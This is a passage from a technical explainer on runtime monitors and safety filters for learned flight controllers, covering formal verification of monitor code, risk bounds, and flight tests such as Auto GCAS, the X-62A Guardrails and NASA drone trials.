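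A shared model lets the monitor use the best sensors, and engineers can check statements about objects much more easily than millions of pixel values. But the monitor loses its independence. If the network overlooks the person in grey overalls, the model shows an empty pad, and even a perfect check of the descent against the model will approve the landing. The paper advises against treating the model as unquestionable truth, and Fenn and colleagues left its suitability for aviation to future work. For a landing pad, a shared model seems useful for consistency checks, but only a separate sensor can reveal an object missing from it.

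Engineers can also accept that perception will make mistakes and design the monitor to account for them. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) considers an aircraft landing at an airport where the monitor receives only the perceived positions of vehicles on the ground. It defines a "cautious" monitor as one whose risk estimate is never lower than that of an ideal monitor with the same observations. Even the ideal monitor can be wrong, because the observations do not fully reveal where the vehicles are.

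If engineers have a model of how often and in what way perception goes wrong, a computer can check the monitor systematically. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) checks whether any sequence of observations, up to a chosen length, would be dangerous without raising an alarm. The result is reliable only if the error model is accurate, and for a camera network that model has to come from data.

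### From a sentence to flight code

When trustworthy measurements are available, engineers can trace a requirement all the way to the monitor's code. Consider the rule that an aircraft must stay "well clear" of others. Dutle, Titolo and colleagues (2020), in *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight*, describe a NASA process that starts with a sentence in restricted English. A tool called FRET translates the sentence into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold over time, and Copilot generates the monitor from that. In temporal logic, the rule might become:

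G ¬(horizontal violation ∧ vertical violation)

G means "at every moment", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The two violations still need exact definitions. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, use a published definition based on the other aircraft's relative position s and relative velocity v. The time until the two aircraft are horizontally closest, and their distance apart at that time, are:

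t = −(s · v) / |v|²

d = |s + tv|

A horizontal violation occurs if the aircraft are already within a set distance D of each other, or will come within D in less than a set time T. The vertical rule is similar, but uses the difference in altitude and the time until the altitudes match.

Suppose the other aircraft is 6,000 feet ahead and 500 feet to one side, and closing at 200 feet per second. In 30 seconds the two will be at their closest, 500 feet apart. With illustrative limits of 4,000 feet and 35 seconds, this is already a horizontal violation, although they are still more than a mile apart. If they are also at the same altitude, the monitor must respond.

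In Copilot, each measurement is a stream, meaning a sequence with one value for each time step. The specification defines t, d and the two violations as further streams, and ends with a line that names the function to call when both violations are true:

`trigger "well_clear_violation" (wcv tcpa s sz v vz) []`

Copilot translates this into a short C program. At each step, the program reads the current positions and velocities, evaluates the formulas and calls the named function if there is a violation. Other engineers write that function, which would select the backup in a runtime assurance system.

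The translation to C could introduce errors, so Scott and colleagues built a tool, CopilotVerifier, that checks each generated program against its specification. It proves that the two start in matching states, that a step from matching states leads to matching states, and that both call the same functions with the same values. They therefore match after any number of steps. The well-clear monitor stores no past values, so only one substantial statement needed proving, which took less than a second. The tool also found errors in Copilot, which the team has since fixed. In one case, the C code for the function that returns a number's sign gave 1 for zero, while the specification gave 0.

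The proof leaves several things to other evidence:

- **The rule.** If D is too small, the program will correctly enforce a distance that is too small.
- **The arithmetic.** The tool normally proves that both versions perform the same decimal calculations in the same order. It does not prove that rounding is harmless or that the program never divides by a number close to zero.
- **The compiler.** CopilotVerifier analyses a version compiled without optimisation. Developers who optimise the final program have to trust the compiler to preserve its behaviour.
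- **The connections.** The proof assumes that the function the monitor calls does not corrupt the monitor's memory. Another tool, Ogma, generates the code that links a monitor to the flight software, which reduces the opportunity for mistakes.
- **Time and memory.** For monitors that flew on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center, the team used randomised tests and measurements to show that both stayed within bounds.

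A proof about the monitor's code also does not show that the monitor, switch and backup together keep the aircraft safe. *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (Slagel, White and colleagues, 2024) addresses that larger problem for uncrewed aircraft.

Air-taxi developers have tried a similar approach with RTLola, another stream-based language. In *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2024) integrated RTLola monitors into aircraft designed by the German manufacturer Volocopter. They put a separate layer between the monitor and its environment, so the part generated from the specification stays the same when the environment changes. Torens and colleagues examined how RTLola could meet the certification objectives for software, including the links from requirements to code. RTLola's tools can calculate, before a monitor runs, how much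 memory it will need.

### Putting a number on an imperfect monitor

No monitor will be perfect, so a developer needs to use its measured errors to estimate the risk to the whole aircraft. According to Al-Eryani, Kaczmarek does this in a 2026 paper in *Neurocomputing* by treating the monitor as an unreliable sensor with measured rates of misses and false alarms and a measured spread of delays. The paper derives a limit on the probability of failure over a set period.

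The delays matter because a late alarm is as bad as none. If a monitor misses a fraction p of unsafe commands and responds too late to a fraction q of the rest, the share it fails to stop is:

p + (1 − p) × q

The risk budget allowed the eCRM-001's monitor to miss about 8 unsafe commands in 100,000. A monitor that failed to notice only 2 in 100,000 would still exceed that limit if 10 in 100,000 of its alarms came too late, because the total would be 12 in 100,000.

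*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* seeks a limit that holds whatever the learned controller does. It starts from η, the risk left over in the design-time safety argument, and αₜ, the greatest chance that the monitor approves an unrecoverable action at check t. The simplest way to combine them is to add them:

risk ≤ η + α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T

This is very demanding. The eCRM-001's final descent lasts 400 checks, so even if η were zero and the descent could use the whole allowance of about one catastrophe in 21 million flights, the monitor could be wrong at only about one check in 8 billion. The risk budget allowed a far higher error rate, on the assumption that the learned controller rarely issues an unsafe command.

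A limit based on recorded failures is more practical for perception. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) combines a monitor for perception faults with a controller that always keeps a fallback available, and proves that:

P(safe) ≥ 1 − δ − 1/(N + 1) − TV

Here δ is the miss rate the designer chose, N is the number of recordings used to set the alarm threshold, and TV measures how much the faults in service differ from the recorded ones, from 0 (no difference) to 1. The second term alone would exceed the eCRM-001's allowance for misses unless the developer had about 12,500 recordings. TV is a bigger problem, because nobody can measure it until the faults in service have occurred.

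*RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors on learned robot controllers. One learned monitor, set to a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, had a rate of 26.5 per cent. In the main comparison, each monitor raised its alarm too late for recovery in more than half of the episodes where the times of the alarm and the last recoverable moment could both be established, although that moment often came early.

The study also found that a common way of scoring monitors can be badly misleading. All 262 failures in its data were attempts that ran out of time, so they lasted longer than most successes. A monitor that only counted the steps since the robot last made progress scored 0.979, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. When the researchers corrected for the length of the attempts, its score fell to 0.637. A developer who used the miss rate from the first score in any of these formulas would get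 an overly optimistic result, because the monitor was mostly tracking how long an attempt had lasted.

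## What have flight tests and simulations shown?

The rates in a risk budget have to come from testing or service. Most of the experience so far comes from military jets, where the monitor supervises a human pilot. Tests with learned controllers are smaller, and in several of them engineers deliberately made the controller misbehave to see whether the monitor would step in.

### Auto GCAS and its human pilots

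The US Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to its F-16s in autumn 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain and starts a roll and pull-up when the pilot is about to run out of time to avoid the ground. The pilot has the same role in this system as the learned controller has on the eCRM-001.

In their tutorial, Hobbs and colleagues describe a recovery over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g at more than 400 knots. The aircraft went into a dive and fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered a recovery by radio at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. A recorded voice in the cockpit warned of the altitude and then told the pilot to pull up. The unconscious pilot did not respond. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third radio call and recovered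 the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground, about three seconds from impact at the dive's average rate of descent.

In an undated account of a later project, NASA credited Auto GCAS with saving 10 F-16 pilots and said one more case was under review. The current total may be higher. The technology is also spreading. Lockheed Martin will supply Israel with a system that can take control of an F-16 in an emergency and prevent a crash, according to Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026), an Israeli news report.

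The count is good evidence that the architecture can work in service, but calculating a miss rate would also require the number of dives that the system should have stopped and did not. *Certification strategies using run-time safety assurance for part 23 autopilot systems* (Hook, Clark and colleagues, 2016) gives the closest figure, an estimate that such systems might prevent up to 98 per cent of the accidents in which military pilots fly a controllable aircraft into the ground. If the other 2 per cent were all missed interventions, the miss rate would be 250 times what the risk budget allowed the eCRM-001. This is tolerable on a fighter because the pilot avoids the ground on almost every flight, and the system only has to improve on the pilot's record. A developer who takes no credit for a learned controller can't rely on the controller to avoid the ground as the fighter's system relies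 on the pilot.

Flight tests of Auto GCAS also provide some evidence on needless interventions. Some pilots believed they had flown the recovery themselves, but the data later showed that the system had started it slightly earlier. Skoog and Hook (2019) mention this in *Initial Investigations Into Alternate Certification Approaches Using Run-Time Assurance* as a lesson about cockpit displays. The pilots' mistake also suggests that the system's timing was close to their own, and that pilots' memories are unreliable for counting interventions.

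The F-16's record supports using a simple monitor with a fixed recovery manoeuvre, but it is much weaker evidence about supervising a neural network. A pilot's blackout does not affect the aircraft's navigation or terrain map, so the pilot and the monitor are unlikely to fail for the same reason. A neural network, however, may use the same bad sensor reading as the monitor, and it may keep issuing dangerous commands after a recovery.

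### A pilot who tried to break the limits

An AI agent can fly the X-62A VISTA, one of the aircraft considered for "Have Leash". *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* reports September 2024 flight tests of a safety filter on this aircraft, but a human pilot was flying. The pilot was told to try to exceed the limits, and was therefore a reasonable substitute for a faulty controller.

The filter, called Guardrails, mixes two commands:

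command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

The backup is a level turn through 180 degrees. Guardrails repeatedly predicts where that turn would take the aircraft and finds the smallest margin along the way, h, much as Peterson and colleagues did for the eCRM-001. The share given to the backup is then:

λ = e^(−βh), with h counted as zero if it is negative

The constant β sets how early the backup starts to affect the command. The backup supplies 5 per cent of the command when βh is 3, 37 per cent when βh is 1, and all of it at the edge of the recoverable region.

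The team flew 14 test points on five flights. The limits included an altitude range of 18,700 to 22,700 feet, a geofence, and a range of 0.2 to 4 g. In one test, the pilot spent ten minutes trying to break several limits at once. The team reports success on every test point, and the aircraft stayed inside the altitude limits and the geofence.

The aircraft exceeded the g limits by fractions of a g. Guardrails kept its own commands within the limits, but the aircraft's real response is more complicated than the simple delay in the team's model. The overshoot hardly matters at 4 g with a fit pilot aboard. It is still an example of a boundary that came from the wrong model, and a designer who needed 4 g to be a hard limit would have to command less than 4 g.

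The tests also showed a drawback of intervening early. Guardrails became active relatively far from the altitude floor, and when the pilot kept pushing down, the aircraft bobbed up and down near the limit as authority shifted between pilot and backup. A stronger response from the backup would have reduced the bobbing, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control.

Perhaps the most useful result was the discovery of a hazard that the limits did not cover. On some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, which can be dangerous even at a safe altitude, and the team now suggests adding limits on pitch and angle of attack.

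It makes sense to begin with a human attacker because engineers can repeat a scripted attack exactly, so they know which dangerous command the monitor should have caught. Hobbs and colleagues planned the same for "Have Leash", with some tests of collision avoidance and the geofence using a scripted controller and others using the network. Tests with the network are still necessary because it might find combinations of commands that a pilot would not think of.

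### A neural network that steers on the ground

Collins Aerospace and its partners demonstrated runtime assurance around an actual neural network, using Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. The network used camera images to estimate the taxiing aircraft's distance from the centreline, and the aircraft steered by that estimate. The monitor had to keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway without stopping it unnecessarily.

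To do this, the monitor needed its own estimate of the distance from the centreline. Cofer describes three conventional sources:

- **Satellite navigation.** The monitor adds up the measured velocity over time to track the aircraft's sideways movement. This is the preferred source.
- **Conventional computer vision.** Software finds the painted line by its edges and pattern. The monitor uses it if satellite navigation is unavailable or less accurate, and also to correct the satellite estimate.
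- **Inertial sensors.** The monitor adds up measured accelerations, starting from the best estimate that the other sources gave. This is the last resort.

The order makes sense because of how errors grow. A steady velocity error of 0.1 feet per second puts the position off by 1 foot after 10 seconds and 2 feet after 20 seconds. A steady acceleration error of 0.1 feet per second squared puts it off by 5 feet after 10 seconds and 20 feet after 20 seconds.

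The backup had two stages, slowing down and stopping. The monitor compared both the aircraft's current position and its predicted stopping point with the limits. For example, an aircraft taxiing at 20 feet per second, pointing 5 degrees away from the centreline and braking at 5 feet per second squared, needs 40 feet to stop and drifts 3.5 feet sideways in that distance. At half the speed, it needs 10 feet and drifts less than 1 foot. Slowing down therefore allows time for the network's estimate to improve and the monitor's uncertainty to fall before the aircraft has to stop on the runway. Another monitor checked whether the camera images resembled the training data, which helped determine when to return to normal speed.

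Besides the network trained only on morning images, Cofer's team tested one at noon that had been trained only on afternoon images. In both cases the monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer presents these as individual demonstrations and doesn't report the number of runs, so they can't be used to estimate the rate of missed or needless interventions.

The demonstration tested fairly easy cases for the monitor. A badly trained network drifts in a way that a position check can detect, and an aircraft on the ground can stop as a simple backup. The demonstration provides less evidence about rare errors in a well-trained network, or about faults that affect two parts at once. For instance, if the vision monitor uses the same camera as the network, low sun could mislead both during a satellite outage.

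### From taxiing to avoiding another aircraft

The group then moved to collision avoidance in flight, where an aircraft cannot stop. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a demonstration with a test aircraft and a second aircraft acting as the intruder. When the test aircraft received a collision alert, a neural network and a conventional backup planner each produced an avoidance route. The runtime assurance system predicted the paths of both aircraft, assessed whether each route would keep them well clear, and selected the route to fly.

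This monitor checks a plan before the aircraft follows it, whereas the taxiing monitor responded only after the aircraft's position had deteriorated. The earlier check leaves more time to respond, but the monitor has to predict what another aircraft will do. If the intruder turns after the check, a route that looked safe may lead straight towards it. One of the team's scenarios repeated the planning during the encounter so that the assessment covered a longer period. The others included various approach angles, a moving area of bad weather, and a deliberately defective network.

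In Cofer's diagram, the intruder's position comes from its ADS-B broadcast. Relying on that broadcast is reasonable in a test where the team controls both aircraft, but in service another sensor would need to confirm the position.

Collins also analysed Boeing's collision avoidance network with Marabou, a tool that checks mathematically whether a network has a stated property. The network always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction within 2,750 metres, as it should. But the analysis found a case in which the network did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. A few test encounters could easily have missed this, because they cover only a few of the possible positions and speeds. The team also needed the flights, because the analysis does not cover a late position report or a slow switch.

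Boeing appears to have trained the network by trial and reward, since Cofer's notes refer to improving its "Reinforcement Learning results". The demonstration is therefore relevant to learned flight control in general, although the network chose a route and conventional software flew it. A network that moves the control surfaces directly can create a hazard much faster, and it produces no plan for the monitor to inspect.

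Zubyk (2026), in *Evaluating Runtime Monitoring for Reinforcement Learning-Based Flight Control*, added a runtime monitor to a reinforcement-learning controller that flew between waypoints in simulation, with and without disturbances. The thesis measures compliance with safety limits, mission success and computing load, and describes a trade-off between performance and assurance. Measuring all three is the right approach, but the result depends on how well the simulated disturbances match real ones, and a controller trained in a simulator may have learned to exploit the simulator's simplifications.

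### NASA's drones and their virtual city

NASA's Langley Research Center published a larger set of flights, with an ordinary commercial autopilot in place of a learned controller. Ancel, Moore and colleagues, in *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, fitted an eight-rotor drone with separate computers that watched for hazards and could change the autopilot's mode:

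| Hazard | What triggers a response | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | The drone comes within 50 feet | Hover |
| Battery | Less than 200 seconds of flight remain | Land immediately |
| Pilot's radio link | The control signal fails | Fly to an assigned landing point |
| Satellite navigation | Too few satellites or too much position error | Land immediately |
| Geofence | After a total power loss, the drone would fall outside the boundary | Land immediately |
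| Loss of control | The combination of its likelihood and the people below is too dangerous | Land immediately or fly to the assigned point |

If several hazards arose together, landing immediately took priority over landing at the assigned point, which took priority over hovering. Another monitor, which the team generated with Copilot, checked that the autopilot could carry out the chosen command. For example, it would not allow a hover if the autopilot had lost its position.

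The team first made 61 flights, between August 2021 and July 2022, in which the computers recorded what they would have done but could not affect the drone. It then made 54 flights, between July 2022 and October 2023, in which the computers could change the autopilot's mode. A pilot could disconnect the computers at any time, and took over after each intervention to fly the drone past the hazard.

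The test range was empty, so the team simulated the buildings and crowds in software, along with the wind. They gave the system a steady simulated wind of 8 metres per second, which made it treat the chance of losing control as at least 10 per cent. Its response then depended mainly on how many simulated people were below.

On one flight the system intervened four times: two hovers near virtual buildings, one diversion to the assigned landing point and one immediate landing. On another it responded six times, and the autopilot's own safety function responded once, when a real radio signal weakened. That flight ended after the battery monitor commanded an immediate landing, and the pilot took over and flew the drone back to the launch point.

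The software responded as designed, with no significant delays or errors, but two of its manoeuvres raised doubts about the design. On the first flight, it began an immediate landing over a dense virtual crowd, in a narrow gap between two buildings. The rule exists because a controlled descent is better than a fall, but the drone was healthy, and descending would have taken it towards the people the rule was meant to protect. During the earlier diversion, the software also ignored an obstacle alert because hovering had a lower priority, and the assigned landing point might have been on the far side of the building. The pilot took over within seconds in both cases, so the flights did not show how either manoeuvre would have ended.

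A more basic gap is that the system relied on the autopilot it was guarding for both hovering and landing, so it could not have helped if that autopilot had lost the ability to fly. Ancel and colleagues acknowledge that a full design needs an independent, highly assured controller. They also describe the virtual hazards as good for verification but not enough for full validation. The flights confirmed that the software followed its rules, but did not settle whether those rules would protect people in a real city.

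### When the backup is a surprised pilot

The FAA sponsored Skoog and Hook's study because cheap autopilots could make light aircraft safer. Per mile, people in light aircraft are about 11 times as likely to die as people in cars, and loss of control accounts for more than 40 per cent of the fatal accidents. Even a simple autopilot could prevent some of these accidents, but fitting one to a Cessna 182 cost $20,000 to $25,000, sometimes more than the aircraft was worth. A monitor would let owners fit a cheaper, uncertified autopilot, with the pilot as the backup.

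The first flights used a small drone. The team deliberately fed its autopilot unreliable position data, which would eventually send the drone out of control. The monitor compared each position with the one before and handed control to a human pilot if the jump was too large.

The safety monitor worked, but it triggered several times on every flight. The changes of control became so routine that it was sometimes unclear who was flying. The team also tried delaying the pilot's alert, and concluded that the alert needs to be prompt and hard to ignore.

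The pilot also needs time to react. In an analysis for the same study, the University of Tulsa used a simplified aircraft that can only roll and must never bank beyond 90 degrees. If the pilot immediately applies full opposite control, the aircraft banks further by this many degrees before it stops rolling:

p/2 − 22.5 × ln(1 + p/45)

Here p is the roll rate at the moment of takeover, in degrees per second, and ln is the natural logarithm. For a roll rate of 45 degrees per second, the model gives these limits:

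| Pilot's response | Further bank | Monitor must act by |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 6.9° | 83.1° |
| After half a second | 15.5° | 74.5° |
| None | 22.5° | 67.5° |

Half a second of reaction time more than doubles how much further the aircraft banks. The result in the last row is surprisingly mild because the model aircraft stops rolling by itself once the autopilot disengages. A real aircraft left at a steep bank will also start to descend and gain speed, and a pilot who was looking at a map may well need more than half a second to understand what has happened.

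Adaptive Aerospace Group, a company that took part in the study, proposed much more cautious limits for tests on a Cessna R182. The monitor would disconnect the autopilot at 30 degrees of bank, or at 80 knots with the flaps up, which is 20 knots above the stall. It would also act if the aircraft was within five seconds of crossing a speed limit. A speed limit is useful because even a certified autopilot can stall the aircraft. The R182's existing one has no airspeed information, so it can hold a climb that the engine cannot sustain.

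The company wanted to install a second, uncertified autopilot for the flights, and its manufacturer had agreed to make it behave incorrectly on request. The study describes these tests only as plans, so its flight evidence comes from the small drone.

### What the results establish about missed and needless interventions

No set of results here comes close to confirming the miss rate in the eCRM-001's risk budget. If a monitor succeeds in n independent and representative trials without a miss, the highest miss rate still consistent with that result, at 95 per cent confidence, is:

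1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The table applies this formula generously, as if every trial met those conditions:

| Evidence | Successes | Miss rate could still be |
|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS rescues in NASA's count | 10 | 26% |
| Guardrails test points on the X-62A | 14 | 19% |
| Randomised runs of one scenario by Miller and colleagues | 100 | 3% |
| What the eCRM-001's budget would need | About 37,000 | 0.008% |

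The first row gives the most favorable picture, because a list of rescues excludes failures by definition. The third row comes from simulation, where more runs are easy to add, but 37,000 simulated successes would establish the miss rate only for the aircraft, sensors and faults as modeled in the simulator.

Ordinary flying would take too long to provide the missing trials. In the budget, the learned controller issues one unsafe command per 1,000 hours, so 37,000 unsafe commands would take 37 million flight hours. Engineers instead have to create dangerous situations deliberately, with a defective network, false data or a hostile pilot, and then argue that these cases resemble real ones. Flights are most valuable here for testing the simulator. After results like the X-62A's overshoots and loss of speed, engineers should correct the model before running it another 10,000 times.

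Needless interventions are much easier to measure in flight. The budget allowed one per 1,000 hours, and about 3,000 representative hours without one would support that rate. In the FAA-sponsored study, the small drone's monitor took over frequently, and with normal position data it would have failed such a test on its first flight. But the team had corrupted the data, so the takeovers are weak evidence of how a monitor with good sensors would perform.

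An intervention also makes it harder to judge whether it was necessary, because nobody can observe what the original controller would have done after the backup took over. This affects any monitor that takes control during a test, as well as Auto GCAS, where reviewers have to judge whether the pilot would have recovered in time. NASA's first 61 flights avoided the problem by recording the monitor's decisions without acting on them. An air-taxi developer could do the same during hand-flown landings, or with the learned controller flying and a trained pilot ready to take over. Every alarm followed by a normal landing would then count as needless, and any landing in which the pilot had to step in before the alarm would count as a possible miss.
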